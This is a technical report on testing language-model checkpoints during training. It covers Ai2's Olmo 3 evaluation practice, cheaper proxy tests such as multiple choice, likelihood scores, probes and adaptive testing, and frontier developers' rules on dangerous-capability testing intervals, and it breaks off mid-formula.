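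Post-training may change even a very stable ranking of base models. The Chinese company Ant Group therefore chose benchmarks for its Ling 2.0 models by how stable they were during training and how well they agreed with the models' ranking after post-training. Ai2 dealt with the same risk by briefly fine-tuning its midtraining candidates and testing them again. It also tried its post-training tests directly on base models, but concluded that most disagreements between their results and those of the Main suite were noise.

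### Why a checkpoint scores too low

Averaging makes scores steadier but doesn't correct an error that affects every mid-run checkpoint in the same direction. That error comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the rate rose to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, declined slowly to about a tenth of the peak over 5.5 trillion tokens, and then fell to zero in midtraining. While the rate is high, each batch of text moves the weights too far, and the next batch moves them elsewhere. As the rate falls, the weights settle and scores rise.

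*EvoLM* (2025), an experiment on how training choices affect later performance, found that intermediate checkpoints scored below models fully trained on the same number of tokens. Only the fully trained models had gone through the whole decline of the learning rate. A developer who treats a checkpoint's score as the ability of a model with that much training will therefore underestimate that ability. This hardly matters when comparing two runs on the same schedule, but it matters a great deal when testing for dangerous abilities, because someone who stole the checkpoint could lower the learning rate and close the gap with comparatively little further training.

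The direct remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while the learning rate falls to zero, and test the copy. Ettinger and colleagues consider it feasible to do this at regular intervals for a model with 7 billion weights but "prohibitively expensive" for one with 32 billion. For example, ten such branches of 50 billion tokens each would add 9% to the larger model's pre-training.

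For that model they merged checkpoints instead. At regular intervals they took four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, averaged their weights, and tested the resulting model. At the speed they report, 1,000 steps took about 70 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, so the four checkpoints span about three and a half hours of a run that lasted more than six weeks.

Some simple mathematics shows why this works. Let θ* be the weights towards which training is settling. Close to them, the loss is approximately

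L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. If the high learning rate scatters checkpoints at random around θ* with covariance Σ, a typical checkpoint has an excess loss of ½ tr(HΣ). The mean of k independently scattered checkpoints has an excess of ½ tr(HΣ)/k, so merging four removes three quarters of it. The real gain is smaller, because checkpoints saved an hour apart share some of their error and because θ* itself moves as the model learns.

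Merging checkpoints' weights is easy to confuse with averaging their scores. Averaging the scores of four checkpoints takes four tests and gives a steadier estimate of how good a typical checkpoint is. Merging their weights first means running only one test, on a model that never existed during training and is probably better than any of the four. Ling 2.0's developers also merge checkpoints before testing, and they use pass@k to test base models.

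Ai2 found that merging checkpoints worked well enough to use in the finished model. It ran the midtraining of the larger model twice with different random seeds. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics tests, and the merged model scored 69.7. After the long-document training stage, Ai2 merged the last three checkpoints of a single run. Early experiments with the smaller model showed no similar gain, so Ai2 used a single midtraining run for that model. The benefit of merging apparently has to be tested for each model.

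### How scores changed the training

The tests had the most influence on the choice of midtraining data. To try out a new data set, Ai2 usually mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web pages and trained an existing checkpoint on the mixture while the learning rate fell. It trained a second copy of the checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of web pages. This control is essential because scores tend to rise as the learning rate falls, whatever the data. Ai2 did not use it in every trial, however. It reports its mathematics results relative to the checkpoint before the extra training, so those gains include any improvement that more training on any data would have brought.

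These short trials showed that most data sets help some skills and harm others. Compared with web pages alone, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Examples of worked reasoning raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Ai2 kept both data sets. For mathematics alone, it assessed 25 sources in 80 trials and kept five.

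Ai2 tested promising data in five rounds of full trial runs, each run using 100 billion tokens. Between the first round and the last, the mathematics average rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the code average from 23.4 to 27.7. After brief fine-tuning, the average on the post-training suite rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Ettinger and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the groups, but the score for filling gaps in code fell from 31.9 to 29.4 between the third round and the fifth. The final mixture was a compromise, which Ai2 compared with two deliberately unbalanced mixtures. The one without question-and-answer data scored 60.8 in mathematics, against 57.3 for the final mixture, but its non-science multiple-choice average was 69.6, against 77.4. The one without mathematics, code and reasoning data scored 27.5 in mathematics.

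In one trial, Ai2 included example conversations with the special markers that chat models use to separate turns, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. The model had begun to write the markers into its answers, and the software that extracts the answers could no longer read them. When Ai2 wrote the separators as ordinary text instead, the score was 46.0, so it left the markers for post-training. If the engineers had looked only at the total, they might have thrown out good data because of a fault in reading the answers.

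Scores can also be too high if the training data contain the test. Ai2 wrote a program that searches midtraining data for passages matching its benchmark questions, and found complete test sets in some popular collections. It removed the matches before the fifth round, then trained a second model with them left in. The contaminated model scored noticeably higher on MATH and on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. It scored lower on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. The effect of a leak is therefore hard to predict, and a jump in a checkpoint's scores soon after training switches to new data is suspect until someone has searched that data for the test.

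Testing at the end of each stage also revealed losses. For the model with 32 billion weights, the main averages were:

| After | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Short answers and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Midtraining, merged | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| Long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

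In a small trial, Ai2 found that a mixture with 66% long documents lowered scores on part of the Main suite by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by only 0.8, so it chose the second. In the real run, the mathematics average still fell by 8.3 points, while most other averages hardly changed. An acceptable average in the trial did not rule out a large loss in one skill. Ai2 accepted the loss to get a model that can work with long texts.

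In post-training, the tests helped Ai2 choose settings. For the supervised stage, Ai2 trained the larger model at four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on testing, merging and checking. The final version merges two of the candidates. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 tried data sets one at a time on the smaller model and watched the scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps before deciding on a mixture. It released the larger model after 750 steps but continued the run to 2,300 because scores were still rising. Over those extra steps, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. While Ai2 was developing this recipe on the smaller model, testing took 10% to 20% of the compute, mainly because reasoning models write long answers.

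### When is a difference real?

Many of the differences above are only a few points, and some are small enough to be due to chance. The simplest check treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions one might have asked. On n questions, a success rate p then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.58 points for 1,000 questions and a rate of 50%. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.24 points. To pass the usual 95% test, two checkpoints would have to differ by more than 1.96 of these standard errors, or about 4.4 points.

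This margin is wider than it needs to be if both checkpoints answer the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these don't help measure the difference. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 questions change outcome, 60 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, so the score rises by 2 points. If the changes were random, the gap between the two groups would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10 questions. The actual gap is 20, or two standard deviations, which just passes the test. Comparing the checkpoints question by question can therefore detect a difference of 2 points, while comparing their totals can detect only differences of at least 4.4. Both margins halve with four times as many questions, so it is worth using full question sets.

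A result that barely passes would often fail on a repeat of the test with new questions. Statisticians therefore also calculate a minimum detectable effect, commonly the true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 points for the paired comparison and 6.3 for the unpaired one. A developer who expects a new data set to add one point can thus tell before training that 1,000 questions are too few.

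The calculation leaves out two kinds of variation. First, models that sample their answers give different ones each time. Ai2 ran 14 models three times each on its post-training tests and found an average standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU. Two single runs of the same model on GPQA can therefore differ by 4 points. Second, there is noise between checkpoints. A paired comparison may correctly show that one checkpoint is better than the last, but the advantage may be gone by the next, so further checkpoints are needed to see whether it lasts. Testing many tasks also produces false positives. With 43 tasks at the 95% level, about two will show a "significant" change between any two checkpoints even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

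Ai2 has since built some of these checks into its software. Its first attempt to make evaluation consistent was OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, in 2024. According to Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), researchers had been scoring the same models on the same benchmarks with different prompts and question formats, so claims about which model was best often could not be reproduced. OLMES standardized and documented these choices. But it was meant mainly for comparing finished models, while a developer training a model has to run the same tests on successive checkpoints and also add tests and change how they run.

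The new tool, olmo-eval, released by Ai2 in June 2026, separates what a test measures from how the model is run during the test. A "task" contains the questions, the format for presenting them to the model and the rule for scoring answers. A "suite" is a list of tasks to run together. A "harness" contains the run settings, such as the tools the model may use, the scaffold and any second model that acts as judge. An engineer can give a checkpoint the same questions once without tools and once with a search engine, and score both runs the same way. If the score changes, the engineer knows that the harness caused it. Simple question-and-answer tests run directly. Only tests that need isolation, such as those that execute code written by the model, run in a sandbox. A benchmark that comes with its own software can keep using it inside a thin wrapper.

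Every run saves its settings and results in one common format, whichever harness it uses. Comparing two checkpoints is worthless if someone changed the prompt between their tests and kept no record. The software that runs the model can also shift scores, so Ai2 stayed on one version of it while developing Olmo 3. olmo-eval reports the standard error and minimum detectable effect with each score, and a viewer shows two checkpoints' answers to each question side by side. Ai2 recommends this view over the overall average because it can show whether a small change is a real improvement.

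Unlike OLMES, the tool supports agentic tests from the start, so a developer can run them on checkpoints with the same records and statistics as tests that cost less to run. It does not lower the cost of agentic tests or fix the poor performance of base models in ordinary scaffolds. Ai2 has not published a measurement of how many wrong decisions the tool prevents.

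## Two experiments in making checkpoint tests cheaper

Ai2 kept the computation for its generative tests manageable by limiting the number of attempts at each problem, but its models still had to write every answer. Two research groups have tried to estimate the scores without having the model write anything. Hangya and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, turned generative tests into likelihood tests. Liu and colleagues, from the Southern University of Science and Technology in China and from Huawei, trained a small network to predict from a checkpoint's internal states which questions it will answer correctly. Both groups used open models with published checkpoints, so they could also run the generative tests and compare the results.

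### Replacing written answers with choices

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one pass through the network per option, while writing out a solution takes one pass per token. A question with four options therefore needs 4 passes, compared with 200 for a 200-token solution. The number of operations does not fall in proportion, because each of the 4 passes covers the whole question and an answer. Multiple choice is faster mainly because the GPU can process all the tokens of a known answer at once.

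The original tests supply only correct answers, so Hangya and colleagues needed wrong ones. Their simplest method was to use the correct answers to other questions. For example, one question is which European country first abolished capital punishment, and the listed answer is Norway. With this method, the model being tested chooses between Norway, "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", which requires no knowledge of history. The researchers therefore also had a Llama model with 70 billion weights write plausible wrong answers, here Germany, Italy and Poland. For the reading test SQuAD, they used answers to other questions about the same passage. For code, they used the slightly faulty programs that the benchmark's makers provide for a debugging task, which left two options instead of four.

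The researchers compared the formats on eight base models with 1 to 7 billion weights: three Pythia models, three from Ai2's OLMo series, Amber and Crystal. The checkpoints ranged from 20 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, but only one model was trained on as many as 4 trillion, and each Pythia model contributed only five checkpoints. For each model, they calculated the correlation across checkpoints between the score from the cheaper format and the score from the generative one, then averaged the eight correlations. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in step, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

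| Generative test | Correlation, multiple choice | Correlation, likelihood of the right answer | Minutes, written | Minutes, multiple choice | Minutes, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 14.8 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 0.87 | −0.58 | 30.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.19 | 71.7 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| HumanEval in six programming languages | 0.86 | −0.19 | 114.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

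The times are averages for the three Pythia models on a single GPU.

Multiple-choice scores followed the written tests fairly well in all four subjects, but the likelihood of the right answer did so only in mathematics. On TriviaQA, this likelihood fell during training even as the models got better at answering. Hangya and colleagues do not explain the decline, but it could be partly because the measure ignores wrong answers. For example, if the probability of "Norway", the right answer, falls from 10% to 5% while that of "Germany" falls from 12% to 1%, the right answer becomes the more probable of the two, but a test that measures only "Norway" records a decline. In code, the likelihood score correlated well with the written tests for Python (0.78) but negatively for the other five languages (between −0.28 and −0.43).

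Mathematics is probably an exception because the fixed answer includes the working. When the researchers scored only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13. This fits Ai2's success with bits per byte on worked solutions, although Ai2 used that measure to compare models trained on different data rather than to follow one model through training.

Hangya and colleagues report an average speedup of more than 35-fold. Averaging the four ratios for multiple choice gives a similar figure, but most of it comes from the 131-fold speedup on code. Running all four tests would take 23 minutes instead of 232, a tenfold speedup, which would fall to about fivefold without the code test. Part of the gain on code arises because the original test let models write up to 2,048 tokens for each program. On GSM8K, where every option is a full worked solution, multiple choice only halved the time.

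### Can a cheap score reveal a setback?

The correlations are weak evidence that the cheap tests track setbacks, because the eight models came from runs that went well. Two scores that both rise throughout training will correlate strongly even if one misses every temporary fall. However, in Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a summary for practitioners, Gold writes that the cheap tests closely mirror both the "improvements and setbacks" of the originals. An engineer checking whether a new data mixture has damaged a model's mathematics needs a test that reacts to damage, and the study did not include a damaged run.

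On GSM8K, the multiple-choice and written scores had a decent correlation but differently shaped curves. The multiple-choice score rose quickly at first and then flattened, while the written score jumped late in training. The wrong solutions were apparently too easy to rule out. Using only final numbers as options reproduced the late jump better and raised the correlation across all models' pooled checkpoints from 0.56 to 0.90. But the average correlation within each model, which matters to someone watching a single run, fell from 0.71 to 0.48.

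Hangya and colleagues also checked whether the cheaper tests rank different models correctly. They averaged each model's scores over its checkpoints and compared the resulting rankings, finding a rank correlation of 0.90 on GSM8K and TriviaQA. The reported p-values are those for five models, although the study describes eight. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent models swapped places. The agreement is good, but chance can strongly affect a ranking of only five models.

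Using an existing multiple-choice test can sometimes avoid the work of writing answer options. MMLU scores tracked TriviaQA scores about as well as the rewritten version's scores did, with an average correlation of 0.85. Scores on BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that Ai2 dropped, rose with SQuAD scores within each model (0.79), but BoolQ's ranking of the models had little relation to SQuAD's (−0.30).

To predict a model's score on a generative test from its score on the rewritten version, the researchers fitted a straight line through the model's previous three checkpoints. With multiple choice, the average error ranged from 2.5 percentage points for code to 5.4 for TriviaQA. Errors of this size are acceptable for spotting a large change but exceed many of the differences on which Ai2 based its decisions. The method also used actual generative scores from those three checkpoints, so the trial shows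 that a developer could skip one generative test, but not how accurate the predictions would be after several skips in a row. Hangya and colleagues recommend still running generative tests occasionally, and their institute has published the rewritten benchmarks as EvalShortcut.

### Clues in the answer options

A more basic objection to multiple choice is that the options can give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, where another language model had written many of the additional wrong options, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Options written by language models tended to make the problem worse, which is a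 concern for Fraunhofer's plausible wrong answers. The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but a checkpoint may not use them when it also sees the question.

Chandak and colleagues then measured whether different formats give the same verdict on individual questions as proper grading of written answers. They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E),

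where A is the share of questions on which two gradings agree and E is the share expected by chance. For one model with 7 billion weights on the hardest MATH problems, ordinary multiple choice scored only 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave the model credit for problems it could not solve in writing. Comparing the likelihoods of the options, the format that Hangya and colleagues used, scored 0.07, barely better than chance.

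This low agreement doesn't contradict the Fraunhofer correlations, because total scores on the likelihood and written tests can rise together even when the model gets different questions right on each. Chandak and colleagues also tested a model that benefits from reasoning in writing before it answers, which the likelihood format does not allow, while the Fraunhofer models were base models. But the low agreement limits how an engineer can use a likelihood test. The test may show the trend in a subject, but a list of the questions that the checkpoint "failed" would be a poor guide to which ones it cannot answer in writing.

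Several models' rankings on GPQA and MMLU-Pro also changed considerably when Chandak and colleagues made them write their answers instead of choosing from options. Training on multiple-choice material might have a similar effect on a checkpoint, so if its multiple-choice scores rise suddenly after such data enter the training mixture, there is good reason to run a generative test.

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead. The model writes a free answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as a reference answer. A grader with only 1.7 billion weights reached a π of 0.97 on MATH. They found this no more expensive than multiple choice, but their multiple-choice tests also let the models reason in writing, which they often did at greater length than when they had no options. Answer matching therefore wouldn't bring the Fraunhofer savings. It could improve the occasional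 generative tests a developer keeps as a check, except in subjects such as coding, where running the program is a better test, or for questions with many different correct answers.

### Predicting success from internal states

As a model reads a question, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. Liu and colleagues tested whether a small network, which they call a probe, could use these numbers to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly.

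The probe first needs examples. For each training question, the checkpoint writes n answers, and a grader marks each one rᵢ = 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The target is the success rate,

v = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ,

which is the pass@1 of that question. Training then adjusts the probe to reduce the average of (p − v)², where p is the probe's prediction. If the checkpoint solves a problem in two of eight attempts, v is 0.25, and a prediction of 0.40 adds an error of 0.0225. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass over each new question, and the average of its predictions estimates the checkpoint's score.

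Liu and colleagues compared two designs. Their preferred one, the submodel probe, is a small separate network with layers matched to those of the main model:

zₖ = Dₖ(zₖ₋₁ + Wₖhₖ).

hₖ is the main model's internal state at layer k, Wₖ reduces it to the probe's smaller size, and Dₖ is the probe layer that combines the result with what the probe has computed so far. The last layer's output becomes a number between 0 and 1. The alternative uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, giving W + AB. A and B normally change what the model writes, but in the LoRA probe they make the model predict its own success.

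There were two simpler baselines. The linear probe fits a linear regression to the state at each layer and averages the predictions. The loss baseline predicts success from how well the model predicts the text of the question. The researchers tested all four on a checkpoint of the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, taken after 800,000 training steps:

| Test | Submodel probe | LoRA probe | Linear probe | Loss baseline |
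|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| HumanEval | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved question has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Liu and colleagues count a question as solved if the model gets it right in at least half of its attempts. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. An average of 0.79 is clearly useful but far from perfect, and the high figure for HumanEval comes from only 64 test questions.

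A probe would save little if every checkpoint needed a new one, but the submodel probe kept working on later checkpoints. One trained on the checkpoint at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last. The LoRA probe's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.57, probably because its adjustments were fitted to weights that later changed. The submodel design gave similar results on Apertus, a Swiss open model with 8 billion weights, and on the larger Olmo 3 model, where a probe from step 100,000 still reached 0.75 at step 656,000.

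Testing the smaller Olmo 3 base model by generation took 47 minutes per checkpoint, while the probe took three, about 16 times less. But producing the labels took 5.9 hours and training the probe another 2.5. Since the probe saves 44 minutes per checkpoint, it makes up for these 8.4 hours at the twelfth checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, the probe would take 13.4 hours in total, about a sixth of the 78 hours needed for generation. For a reasoning model that writes long answers, each probe test was 232 times faster, but the labels alone took 112 hours, and the method took about nine checkpoints to make up for the preparation time. Liu and colleagues trained separate probes for the base, instruction-following and reasoning models, so a developer who follows their procedure has to repeat the preparation at each of these stages.

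### A good ordering with the wrong total

An AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot show whether their average is right. Suppose a checkpoint solves three of ten questions, and the probe predicts 0.9 for those three and 0.8 for the rest. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the predicted score is 83% and the real score is 30%.

Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights:

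| Checkpoint | Real average score | Predicted average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.79 |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.78 |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.76 |

The probe's prediction fell in both cases, but by only about 30% as much as the model's actual score. With more noise, the model lost 20.5 points and the prediction fell by 6. Liu and colleagues accept that the probe underestimates the damage and suggest running it often as an inexpensive warning of serious trouble. That seems reasonable for a collapse of this size, but a loss of 3 points in one subject, which would matter to an engineer choosing data, might lower the prediction by only 1 point.

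Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's stable AUROC on later checkpoints to a lasting relation between internal states and success. A less favourable explanation is that the probe may have learned largely which questions are hard, which would also keep the AUROC stable because questions that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the next. A predictor given only the questions would help to separate these explanations, but their comparison does not include one. For practical use, they suggest training the probe on the same questions that it will later score. This would make the problem worse, because the probe could then memorise how an old checkpoint did on each question.

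### Does the loss predict ability?

Liu and colleagues' loss baseline compares questions within one checkpoint, using the loss on each question's text. A question in plain English about a difficult theorem may be easy to predict word by word but impossible to answer. Liu and colleagues see the baseline's poor result as support for emergence, the idea that abilities can appear without a matching change in the loss, but the baseline doesn't test this. Whether a model's loss on a large body of text predicts its total score is a separate question, which researchers have argued about for years.

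In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, while the loss improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from coarse metrics. If a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right independently with probability q, it succeeds with probability q²⁰. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the success rate from 1% to 12%, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the rate to 82%. The score appears to jump even though q rises steadily. A finer metric, such as the probability of each token, would have shown the steady progress.

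Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Small-Scale Experiments* and conclude that better metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A jump that comes from the metric can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a working program can't use one with only 18 of its 20 tokens correct, so for that person the ability does arrive late. The finer metric is useful for a warning test because it starts to change earlier, provided the developer knows how it relates to complete success.

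How well the loss predicts that success depends largely on the training data. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or architecture. The relation is much weaker between models trained on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. The rank correlation with results on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, coding and professional knowledge averaged only 0.36. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) emphasises one reason for this, which is that the average loss gives every token the same weight, even those irrelevant to the task.

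Using small models to forecast how large ones will score adds another source of error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from the loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely.

Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, got a more favourable result. In *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks*, O'Neill and Kirkby (2025) fine-tuned models of five sizes on three amounts of data to write clinical notes. The final loss explained 74% of the variation in the notes' scores, and over 90% among models trained on the same amount of data. The researchers tested each model on the task they had trained it to do, so the result agrees with the rule that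 loss is a good guide when the data stay the same. It provides little evidence about pre-training, where one loss has to represent hundreds of skills.

The loss may therefore be a fair guide during a long stretch of pre-training on one data mixture. It becomes a poor guide when the developer switches to midtraining data, which is when engineers most want to know what has changed.

Patel and colleagues' method resembles Fraunhofer's likelihood test but extracts more information from each answer. In a single pass, the model reads a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and software records, at each token, how certain the model is and how highly it ranks the token in the solution. The researchers calculate 80 statistics from these records and learn how to combine them. On tests not used to learn the combination, it ranked the 18 models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54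 for the best single statistic. The researchers also report forecasting scores later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of earlier methods. Learning the combination requires models with known scores, which gives an advantage to large developers with many old checkpoints.

### Asking fewer questions

The simplest way to shorten a generative test is to ask only some of the questions. The multiple-choice version of GSM8K took about half as long as the written test. In that time, a developer could instead have the model write answers to half of the 1,300 questions, which would measure written answers directly, with a standard error of at most 2 points. Rewriting the questions as multiple choice therefore hardly seems worth the effort for GSM8K.

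Liu and colleagues also compared their probe with random sampling of questions. On MMLU, the probe's estimate was off from the full score by 1.6 points and the random sample's by 3.2, but they allowed the sample only 2% of the questions. They got this figure by assuming that preparing the probe takes about as long as one full test and spreading that time over 50 checkpoints. By their own timings, preparation took nearly 11 times as long as a full test. Including the probe's running time, each of the 50 checkpoints would take 13 minutes, enough to run 28% of the generative test. A random sample of that size would have about 3,900 of MMLU's 14,000 questions and a typical error of around half a point, so with equal time, sampling would probably have been more accurate than the probe. Sampling works less well for tests with few questions, since 28% of the 64 HumanEval problems would be only 18.

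Adaptive testing chooses the questions to suit the model, as some computerised school exams do. Most versions use item response theory, which gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

and the answer provides information a²P(1 − P) about θ. If a is 1, a question that the model has an even chance of answering provides 0.25, and one that it would get right 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. Five easy questions thus tell the developer about as much as one well-chosen question.

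The method suits checkpoints because a model's ability changes so much during training. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes software that updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative remaining question. In a simulated training run with 50 checkpoints, the best questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed drastically as the model improved. A fixed short test that works well for early checkpoints may therefore be a poor choice for later ones.

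*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that one adaptive method cut the number of questions by up to 90%. But someone must first estimate every question's difficulty from many other models' answers, which may not exist for a new benchmark or for safety tests. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026) adds that adaptively chosen questions may not represent the whole benchmark, so the raw share of correct answers is misleading without a correction.

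Dropping questions to shorten a test carries a particular risk in safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) builds a fixed short test by discarding questions to which nearly all earlier models responded alike. Such questions do little to distinguish those models. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, a task that every earlier model failed may reveal a new ability in a later one, so it should stay in the test.

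### Larger models, agents and dangerous abilities

Neither study tested a model near the frontier. The largest model had 7 billion weights in the Fraunhofer study and 32 billion in the probe study. Hangya and colleagues suggest that the plain likelihood score might work better for bigger models, but they had too little computing power to test this.

Scaling up either method would not be enough for agentic tests. An agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, so there is no fixed answer whose likelihood one could measure. *APTBench* avoids this problem by asking about recorded runs, with the limits already described. A probe that reads only the opening instructions would have to predict success before the agent has seen any files. Labelling the probe's training data would also take many runs. Liu and colleagues used about 29,500 training questions, most with eight attempts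 each for base models. Eight attempts at each of 500 agentic tasks would be equivalent to running eight full tests and would yield only 500 examples.

Hangya and colleagues left out safety tests because they considered their models too small for them, and Liu and colleagues tested only general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and code. For dangerous abilities, what matters most is whether an error makes the estimate too high or too low. Multiple-choice scores tended to be too high in the MATH comparison, which is tolerable in an early alarm if a fuller test follows. A probe's estimate could be too low, which is more dangerous. Until a model first succeeds at a task, every label is zero, and a probe trained on those labels learns to predict failure. Liu and colleagues did not test their probe on a checkpoint that had suddenly become much better. If it understates rises as much as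 it understated falls, it would show a 20-point jump as 6 points.

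## Developers' rules for testing at fixed intervals

Quick estimates may miss sudden gains, so developers also need full evaluations and a rule for when to run them. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each voluntarily adopted a rule that a full evaluation was due once effective compute had grown by a set factor since the last one. Anthropic has since dropped its rule, and OpenAI increasingly relies on reviews between stages of development.

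### Anthropic's rule, version by version

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. It required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required one every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable with hardly any extra training compute. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation. As a buffer, the evaluations were meant to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level.

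A year later, the company checked how well it had followed these rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that the latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one subject area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

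Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also replaced the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer with more general requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from an attacker and estimate informally how further training would affect the results.

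Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets no interval for capability tests in either compute or time, but requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must give evaluation results for each model it covers, describe the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must cover all released models, but only those internally used models that Anthropic has determined could pose risks well beyond those in earlier reports, either through sabotage or by automating research. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company counts automatically. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has such a model in internal use.

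None of these rules cover a model that is still in training and that nobody yet uses for work. They also do not cover a model in internal use whose main danger is the help it could give with biological weapons, even though thieves could steal its weights. The 30 days begin only once Anthropic has decided that a model is riskier than its predecessors, and the policy sets no date for the tests that would inform that decision.

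Some clauses affect training indirectly. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, and Anthropic regularly briefs its oversight trust on training and capability tests. If Anthropic had a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would have to delay development until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic may well test more than the policy requires, as it did with the training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, but no rule about intervals requires it to keep testing unfinished models.

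### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold

OpenAI set the shortest testing interval in its first Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled. Testers would fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability, then test it with and without safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed, but did not commit, to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

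If a developer tests whenever effective compute has grown by a factor f, a total rise by a factor R brings

n = ⌊log R / log f⌋

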